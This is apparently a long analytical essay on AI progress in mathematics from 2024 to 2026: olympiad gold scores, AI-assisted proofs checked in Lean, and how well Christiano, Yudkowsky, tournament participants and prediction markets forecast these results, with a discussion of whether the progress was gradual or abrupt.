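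The next result came three days after the IMO. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture during the football World Cup final. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. This determinant measures how a map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. Several independent mathematicians have checked the disproof.

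At the end of July, OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Tao had made the same point about olympiad entries. The omission matters less here, because failures on other problems don't invalidate a solution to an open one, but without the number of failures nobody can tell how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

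Litt's argument about long projects was also tested directly that summer. In August Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, writing the intermediate statements, checking each other's statements and proving them. Staff sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. This is good evidence that AI agents can plan and stay consistent over a long project. It is weaker evidence about their ability to do research, because mathematicians had known a proof for three decades and the agents could use Lean to check their code at every step.

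OpenAI then solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its model proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can reach a point where the equations break down. Only one of the seven problems had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

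The controversy was about credit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster described his progress with Alpöge hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof were already circulating, and the company denied all the allegations. Whoever is right, people had done a good deal of the thinking on the problem before any model completed a proof.

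In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's figure of 377, most of them from a single prompt. The two may be counting different things, but either number is far more than AlphaEvolve had produced a year and a half earlier.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

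```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

and which mathematicians can extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. Riemann proposed that the real part is always exactly ½. The positions of these zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is never off by much more than the square root of x.

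AI approached the Riemann hypothesis in three steps within four months. In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to solve it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version failed but improved a longstanding lower bound for the share of zeros whose real part is ½. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than the week before. That was a fair verdict on the paper, since a single zero in the wrong place would refute the hypothesis, but it was a poor predictor of what happened that autumn.

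In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. This version states that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts worked through the proof and understood it, which had not happened with other recent AI proofs.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. His attempt at a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

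Nobody could have marked this proof as coordinators mark an olympiad script. But Lean reduces what people have to read to the statement, which was already in mathlib. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6, … nor the exceptional point 1, then the real part of s is ½.

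One day later the maintainers and users of Lean certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow a list that Kevin Buzzard had published the week before:

1. Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted mathlib's statement.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, without errors and with identical output.
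3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in mathlib.
4. Lean's kernel and several other proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Claude wrote one of the checkers, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). A false proof would have to pass all of them, though Claude's role would be troubling if its checker were the only one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions for the $1 million prize will take longer to meet. They require formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

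A prose proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, appeared within hours. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it the same day.

The proof came sixteen months after Litt's "Obviously not", but his reasoning holds up better than his example. He denied only that the olympiad scores put such a proof clearly on the horizon, and solving five contest problems did not do that. He also asked about autonomous research, and this proof was not autonomous. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. According to Torres, Quanta describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. It is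 hard to judge from outside how much of the proof is Claude's, because the main account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, who announced the proof a day after the company's shares began trading.

The ability to write long arguments without a mistake probably carried over from the olympiad to research more than any particular trick did. This can't be confirmed from public information, because the companies have not published how they trained their research models. Language models reached gold in 2025 without Lean, since a few pages of prose are easy to mark, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both relied on it again because the arguments were beyond what human readers could check.

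### Mathematics and everything else

Williams sets out two readings of the Riemann proof. If the ability behind it is general, systems that outthink people in other fields may be close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The other reading is that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract work such as mathematics and programming, so AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

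The way these systems learned slightly favours the second reading. AlphaProof was rewarded for proofs that Lean verified, and the first reasoning models for matching stored answers. Most professions have no comparable check, and a plan may take years to succeed or fail. But DeepSeek's verifier started from a modest number of expert marks and learned to extend them, so the boundary between fields with such checks and those without is less sharp than it looked in 2024. The same method could work in any field where experts mostly agree on what counts as an error and where confirming an error is easier than spotting it. Much of engineering and some of law might qualify.

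AI research falls in between, and Williams considers it the crucial case. Improving a model involves mathematical optimisation that resembles the work AI now does well, so the proof may be an early sign of faster progress in AI. But while a proof needs only thought and a checker, a new training method also needs experiments, which take time and computing power however clever the proposal is.

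## What forecasters expected and how they fared

In November 2021, two researchers on AI risk estimated the chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Paul Christiano settled on 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky on 16%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, one group of participants put the chance at 8.6% and another at 2.3%. These forecasts show how far the gold-medal scores exceeded informed expectations, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI improved suddenly.

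### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before the most capable systems arrived. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was more likely, meaning a rapid leap from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. They had trouble finding a bet that would test this disagreement. Yudkowsky named several events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, but most of these could only be settled shortly before the end of the world, if at all. The olympiad was easier to bet on because it had a set date and public marks, and the two men gave different probabilities for AI's success in it.

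At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and their median year was 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that chance. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 IMO, started at 4%. He then read through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very good automated theorem prover would do on them. Gold seemed possible to him in two of those years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often solving four problems was enough for gold, so he raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem on a paper.

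In February 2022, after OpenAI announced its first Lean prover, Christiano restated the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* so that both men could be held to them.

| Event, 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | under 8% | over 16% | yes, in 2025 |
| Hardest problem solved | under 4% | no estimate | no |
| Bronze or silver | about 20% | no estimate | silver-level score in 2024, but over the time limit |

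"Hardest problem" usually meant problem 6, with two exceptions. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 did not count. In 2025 the hardest problem under this rule was problem 6, which no system solved. Christiano's low estimate therefore held throughout the period, but only just. Several systems had perfect scores a year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

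One reader of Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, objected that 4% and 8% were too close together. The reader argued that in 2015, a program with special methods for geometry and certain equations might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6, which was a combinatorics problem. In 2025, AI systems did score 35 points without solving problem 6, again a combinatorics problem, but they were general language models.

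Christiano, too, had expected a different route. In 2025 he recalled that his main worry had been a traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less, while hard and unusual combinatorics stayed out of reach of language models. He thought this matched the 2024 result well. It only partly matches 2025, when such combinatorics was still out of reach but the winning systems wrote their proofs in prose and had to solve five problems instead of four.

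### What a gold was supposed to change

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on who chose to try than on steady improvement from larger models. He would also conclude that his error bars were too narrow. A bronze or silver would not change his views, and a gold won without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened, would change them somewhat less than a gold that included it.

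He also said that olympiad performance had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and that because few people had invested in theorem proving, a surprise there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

These two lists support different conclusions. If theorem proving was too neglected to show whether AI progress is smooth, raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% looks like a large change. His explanation also only partly fits the result. OpenAI's small team and short final push support his point about engineering effort, but the team started from models built through years of scaling and heavy investment.

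### Settling the fine print

Yudkowsky called the IMO Grand Challenge's open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano preferred that the system be built before the contest. The difference could have mattered because a model trained in the autumn, after the contest, might have seen the solutions.

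Christiano explained how he would judge the result in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, where people trade predictions with play money. By then only the 2025 contest was left, and he set these conditions:

- The software and the computers had to exist before 15 July 2025, and the developers had to have chosen their settings. He would give them the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest.
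- The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company did not disclose the time and its method seemed to need a lot of computing, he would assume that it had taken longer.
- Only complete solutions counted.
- A system could write many proofs and choose its favourite, but a company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best one.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

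By their own account, OpenAI and Google met most of these conditions, including the time limit. Both published within a week of the second exam paper. Both had five complete proofs, so the rule against partial credit made no difference. Readers have to take the companies' word that they met the condition about repeated attempts, because neither has said how it selected its proofs. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result and the market resolved to yes.

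### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. They had four months to think, and incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

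Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups had also forecast scores on three AI benchmarks: MATH (contest problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
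|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but this is not a good reason to trust them more in general, because they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions that had resolved. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of green hydrogen was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. They also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did.

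Some people working in the field also underestimated its progress. Alexander Wei led the OpenAI team that achieved a gold-medal score in 2025. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, he recalls predicting as a doctoral student in 2021 that the best AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that in his first week at OpenAI he still considered an IMO gold in 2025 really unlikely.

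### What traders thought

Market prices show how opinion changed as evidence came in. Some of the dates below are approximate.

| Time | Market | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the market opened in 2022 | Manifold, gold by 2025 | 40% to 58% |
| 25 July 2024, the day of the silver announcement | Manifold, gold by 2025 | 69% |
| Early 2025 | Manifold, gold by 2025 | 81% to 85% |
| Later in 2025, before the contest | Manifold, gold by 2025 | 45% |
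| Before the contest | Manifold, 2025 contest only | 52% |
| Before the contest | Kalshi | 30% |
| After OpenAI's announcement of 19 July 2025 | Manifold, gold by 2025 | 93% |

The early prices were far above what Christiano, Yudkowsky or the tournament's participants believed, but they are a poor guide to considered opinion, because traders have little reason to correct a price they think is wrong if the profit is years away. One trader who pushed the price down from 58% to 40% complained that the bet would tie up play money for years.

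The price also did not rise steadily as the contest approached. In early 2025, traders commenting on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* discussed whether OpenAI's o3-mini could already win gold on the 2024 paper. In March the same model averaged 0.9 points out of 42 on the USAMO. That result probably explains some of the later fall to 45%, and Christiano's strict conditions may explain some of the rest. The second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, also required AIs to keep to the students' time limits, and its price was similar.

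Other markets had rules that depended on more than mathematical ability, so their prices can't be read as forecasts of it without checking those rules. Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* left verification to the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge and to XTX Markets, which funds the AIMO Prize. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* had about $1 million of trading under rules that relied on the same two schemes. Late trades there priced a yes at a tenth of a cent, even though two companies had announced gold-medal scores. The likely reason is that both schemes require publicly shared systems, and the gold-medal models were private. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also stayed open after July 2025, with an estimate of 28 August 2026.

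### Burnham's forecasts

Greg Burnham's preview for Epoch AI, published shortly before the contest, is more useful than the prices because he made separate forecasts for different kinds of system and problem. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, which would mean bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a solution with real creativity.

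The first forecast can't be scored, because Google's announcement was about Deep Think, not AlphaProof. The second came true easily. The third event also happened, since both gold-medal models solved problem 3. But Burnham had chosen problems 3 and 6 because they are normally the hardest of each day, and Evan Chen rates the difficulty of problem 3 at 25 in 2025, compared with 30 to 45 in the previous four years. Burnham therefore misjudged the difficulty of the exam at least as much as the ability of the models.

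Anyone who solves five of the six problems must solve problem 3 or problem 6, so Burnham's 5% was also an upper limit on his probability that a language model would solve five. Two models did so within weeks. The forecast missed partly because problem 3 was unusually easy, but that does not explain why the models also wrote complete proofs for the other four, when public models had managed two problems on the USAMO.

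### Scoring the surprise

A standard way to compare such forecasts is to measure surprise in bits. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and it happens, the surprise is

```
−log₂(p)
```

An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise if it happens, as much as a coin landing heads. An event with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits, as much as three heads in a row. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and it doesn't happen, the forecaster's surprise is −log₂(1 − p) bits.

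| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise at a gold | Surprise if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Manifold, before the contest | 45% | 1.2 bits | 0.9 bits |

Superforecasters had given the gold a probability slightly below 1 in 32, the chance of five heads in a row, so the result carried just over 5 bits of surprise for them. The traders' figure was lower, but they had at least three more years of evidence than the others, so it does not show that they were better forecasters. Burnham's 5% forecast corresponds to 4.3 bits.

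Yudkowsky did better than Christiano by exactly 1 bit, because he gave the event twice the probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two views change by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

```
new odds = old odds × 16% / 8% = old odds × 2
```

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a move from 50% to 67%. Someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one. If there had been no gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, a gain of about an eighth of a bit for him.

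Even a two-to-one update in Yudkowsky's favor is probably too large, because it treats each forecast as the product of a worldview when each man had spent at most a few hours on the question. A reader of Christiano's post suggested a factor of 1.05 instead, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He also invited Yudkowsky to earn more credit by stating a higher probability in advance, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. Another reader who gave 30% would have beaten Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

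Bets like this one settle arguments slowly. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% is correct. Then 16% of such questions give him 1 bit and the other 84% cost him 0.13 bits, so his average gain is

```
0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits per question
```

The two men had found one question of this kind, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 (6.6 bits) would take about 130 independent ones.

### Early is not the same as sudden

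Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, but they bet on a date, which can't show whether progress was sudden. Suppose gold requires a skill of 100 on some scale, and AI stands at 20 at the start of 2022. A forecaster who expects a gain of 8 a year predicts gold in 2032. If AI instead gains a steady 23 a year, it reaches gold in mid-2025, more than six years early and without any jump. If it gains 8 a year until it reaches 48 and then jumps to 100, it also reaches gold in mid-2025, so the forecaster's error is the same in both cases.

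After the 2025 result, a reader commented on Christiano's post that people had tended to merge slow timelines with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The gold counts more directly against slow timelines than against a smooth takeoff. Christiano wrote in 2025 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected four years earlier, which is fast but within his range.

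Market prices are a little more informative than the date of the gold about how sudden the progress was, because they show when expectations changed. Christiano's 2022 forecast gave gold about an 8% chance (3.6 bits of surprise), while a trader just before the contest gave it 45% (1.2 bits). Informed people therefore had plenty of warning that some AI system might soon reach gold. They had much less warning that a language model would do it by writing five proofs in prose, as Burnham's 5% forecast shows. The warnings don't establish that progress was smooth, since the silver-medal score of 2024 or the first reasoning models could have been jumps. Testing whether it was smooth requires scores from several years on problems of known difficulty.

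## Whether progress was gradual or abrupt

Calling the olympiad results abrupt can mean that they broke an earlier trend, that no weaker system had come close before, or that they came sooner than people expected. Any of these can be true without the others. The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 show only that the gold-medal scores came sooner than expected.

### Measuring a break in a trend

The research group AI Impacts has a procedure for finding breaks. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts a jump into years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed:

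```
discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate
                − years since the last value
```

In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls it substantial at ten years or more and large at a hundred or more. Progress that only makes up for a long wait doesn't count, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once is a jump of zero years. The test requires at least two earlier data points to calculate a rate. The researchers call a jump robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful.

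AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies this test to 38 trends, which the group chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty of them had a substantial jump. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Two famous advances in AI did not qualify. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend from two years of contest results. The rating of the best chess program shows no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

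Whether progress counts as abrupt can depend on the trend line used for comparison. The tonnage of Royal Navy ships had eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbolic one.

The olympiad's maximum score of 42 points also limits the size of the jump this test can detect. Even an overnight rise from 0 to 42 would count as ten years of progress only if earlier systems had been gaining less than about 4 points a year.

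### Four series that disagree

| Series | Values | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Best IMO score by any system | 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025, 42 in 2026 | even growth |
| Best score for prose proofs by a general language model | 10 in March 2025, 35 in July 2025 | a leap |
| Highest MOHS rating solved at the IMO | 40 in 2024, 25 in 2025 | a fall |
| Time that top students need per problem | 0.1, 1, 10, 100 minutes | exponential growth |

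The best AI score at the IMO rose by 7 points a year, so AI Impacts' formula gives the 2026 result a discontinuity of zero. The formula can't test 2024 or 2025, because neither year has two earlier scores.

Extending the series backwards takes guesswork. Leonardo de Moura expected a 2020 entry to score zero, and AlphaGeometry in January 2024 could usually solve the easy geometry problem on an exam, worth 7 points. That is a gain of 2 points a year. At that rate, the rise to 28 points in July 2024 was 10.5 years of progress in half a year, a discontinuity of ten years, which just meets the threshold. But AlphaGeometry solved two problems on some past exams. If it is credited with 14 points, the earlier rate doubles and the discontinuity shrinks to three years, so the ten-year estimate depends on one geometry problem and isn't robust.

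The even growth also depends on counting points earned. The points lost fell from 14 to 7 to 0. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that a measure with a maximum often has a closely related measure with no maximum. Instead of accuracy, for example, one can count the "nines" of reliability, where 99% has two and 99.9% has three. On such a scale, the step from 28 to 35 is one halving of the error rate, and the step from 35 to 42 is infinite.

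Six problems are too few to measure a small error rate, however. A system with a one-in-six chance of failing each problem would still solve all six about a third of the time. Several systems got full marks in 2026, and they probably weren't all lucky, but their true error rates may differ widely. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between expensive and cheap models eventually closes on any bounded scale, because both approach the same maximum. On an unbounded scale, the expensive models may stay ahead indefinitely.

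The jump from 10 to 35 on prose proofs is between a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the test by Petrov and colleagues, and two unreleased ones. The pattern changes when public and unreleased models are considered separately.

| Date | Best public model | Best unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10.3 (USAMO) | – |
| May 2025 | 12.6 (USAMO) | 20.7 (USAMO) |
| July 2025 | 13.3 (IMO) | 35 (IMO) |
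| August 2025 | 16.0 (IMO 2025) | – |
| November 2025 | 35 (IMO 2025) | – |
| March 2026 | 41 (USAMO 2026) | – |

Public models took eight months to go from 10 to 35 points, twice as long as in the headline comparison. A tournament among 32 proofs also helped raise the July and August scores, and the November model, DeepSeekMath-V2, used an enormous amount of computation on problems that were already public.

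Between Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in late March and Deep Think's on 20 May, the best score rose by 1.3 points a week. At that rate, the remaining 14.3 points to the gold-medal score would have taken 11 weeks. They took under 9, so by this estimate the gold came about two weeks ahead of trend. The estimate is very rough because it mixes two exams and different graders, but it is far less than ten years.

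Progress was more abrupt in March. The models released before the USAMO averaged 2 points or less, and within a week of the contest Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored five times as many.

The rating of the hardest problem solved fell from 40 to 25 because the 2025 exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50. AI Impacts tracks the best result to date, so it would keep the value at 40 and show a flat line.

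Evidence from outside that exam is mixed. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested the version of Deep Think that Google released in August on a problem rated 35 that AlphaProof had failed to solve. Deep Think got it wrong in all six attempts. The record probably rose in 2026, since full marks included three problems on which the UK team earned less than a third of the points.

Alexander Wei's posts, collected in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, list four tests with the time a top human needs per problem. The times grow exponentially, by a factor of ten from each test to the next, but the growth per year depends on when models reached each test.

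| Test | Minutes per problem | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.1 | early 2024 |
| MATH (contest problems with short answers) | 1 | mid-2024 |
| AIME | 10 | September 2024 |
| IMO | 100 | July 2025 |

The early dates come from the OpenAI team's recollections. Noam Brown wrote in posts quoted by Willison (2025) that laboratories still used GSM8K in their model releases in 2024. He told Sequoia Capital in an interview that they then used MATH only briefly before moving to the AIME. The date given for the AIME is that of the o1 preview.

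A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or one every 1.8 months over the 18 months from early 2024. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei recalled that his team was working on grade-school problems as much as two years earlier, which would make the doubling time 2.4 months.

The series doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down, because the answer depends on the date used for the AIME step. The table dates that step to o1, which answered only about three quarters of AIME questions correctly. On that dating, the first hundredfold increase took about eight months and the last tenfold increase took ten, so progress slowed down. If the step is dated to March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 90%, the last tenfold increase took four months and progress sped up.

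The solving times are rough too. Wei put the time for a grade-school problem at "a second or two" in the interview, but at six seconds in his post. His figures for the AIME and the IMO are close to the average time each exam allows per problem. The IMO is also the only one of these tests that requires proofs.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated models' time horizons in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. For each model, METR fitted a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks take humans longer. On a set of practice AIME questions, the horizon doubled about every three months. The horizon did not clearly grow more slowly than exponentially in any field METR examined.

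These estimates also have weaknesses. Nobody timed students on the AIME questions, so the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted for how often a good student would fail. METR also warns that many of the estimated time horizons are longer than the longest tasks in the tests.

With a doubling every three months, a tenfold increase takes ten months. Starting from o1's ten-minute problems in September 2024, that rate gives 100-minute problems in July 2025, the month of the gold-medal scores. The exact match is luck, given how loose the dates are, but even a rough match is hard to reconcile with the gold coming many years ahead of the trend.

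### How steady gains can look sudden

The earlier example of a 30-step proof showed how much a small gain in reliability per step can matter. The table extends that example to a proof that needs 50 sound steps. Under the simplifying assumptions that each step succeeds with the same probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of a complete proof is p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | One complete proof | Five complete proofs | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
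|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 0.0003% | 14 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 0.6% | 34 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 8.1% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 77.8% | 29% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 78% | 693 |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing one proof from about 8% to 60%. A gold in 2025 required five proofs, and the chance of completing all five rises mostly between 99% and 99.9%. A researcher who tracked single steps would see slow progress towards 100%, while one who counted medals would see no progress for a long time and then a breakthrough.

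The last column follows a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (a different group from the one that retested Wu's method):

```
number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)
```

To go from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64, a model only has to raise its success rate per step from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%. Each doubling requires about half the gain of the one before. Wei's exponential series could therefore come from progress that appears to be slowing on short questions.

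Real models don't behave this neatly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. When Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, answered without written reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first step, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns.

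The model's reliability also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones a model made. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. When the models had to do several steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, completed more than 100. So a single change of method can produce a jump in performance, at least on simple sums.

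Models can also correct themselves. If a checker catches four out of five errors and the model repairs them properly, reliability rises from 95% to 99%. The chance of a complete proof then rises from 8% to 60% without any improvement in the model's first drafts. This gain depends heavily on the checker, as the failures of Huang and Yang's loop show.

The calculation covers only reliability, but a hard problem may also need an idea. If one of the 50 steps is an idea that the model finds once in a hundred attempts, perfecting the other 49 can't raise the success rate above 1%. Problem 6 of 2025 probably needed such an idea, since public models did not even find the right arrangement of tiles.

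### The earlier dispute about metrics

Researchers argued about sudden improvements in language models before the olympiad results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a catalogue of 137 abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger models. One example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

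In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explained such jumps with the same arithmetic as the step model. An exact answer requires every token to be right, so accuracy falls geometrically with the length of the answer. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden improvements became smooth. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models had been above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

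The addition example illustrates their point. If a correct sum requires three correct digits, the three models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The second gain was larger, but it came with a 13-fold increase in model size, compared with a twofold increase for the first. Per tenfold increase in size, the gain fell from about 64 percentage points to 44.

Later work suggests this explanation is incomplete. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic, since 2724 differs from the correct 9724 in one digit but is off by 7,000. They also report that Du and colleagues still found jumps with a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the right answer.

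*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reconciles some of these findings by training many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the models ended up in two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rises smoothly with size, but a graph with one model per size can look smooth or sudden depending on which cluster each model falls into.

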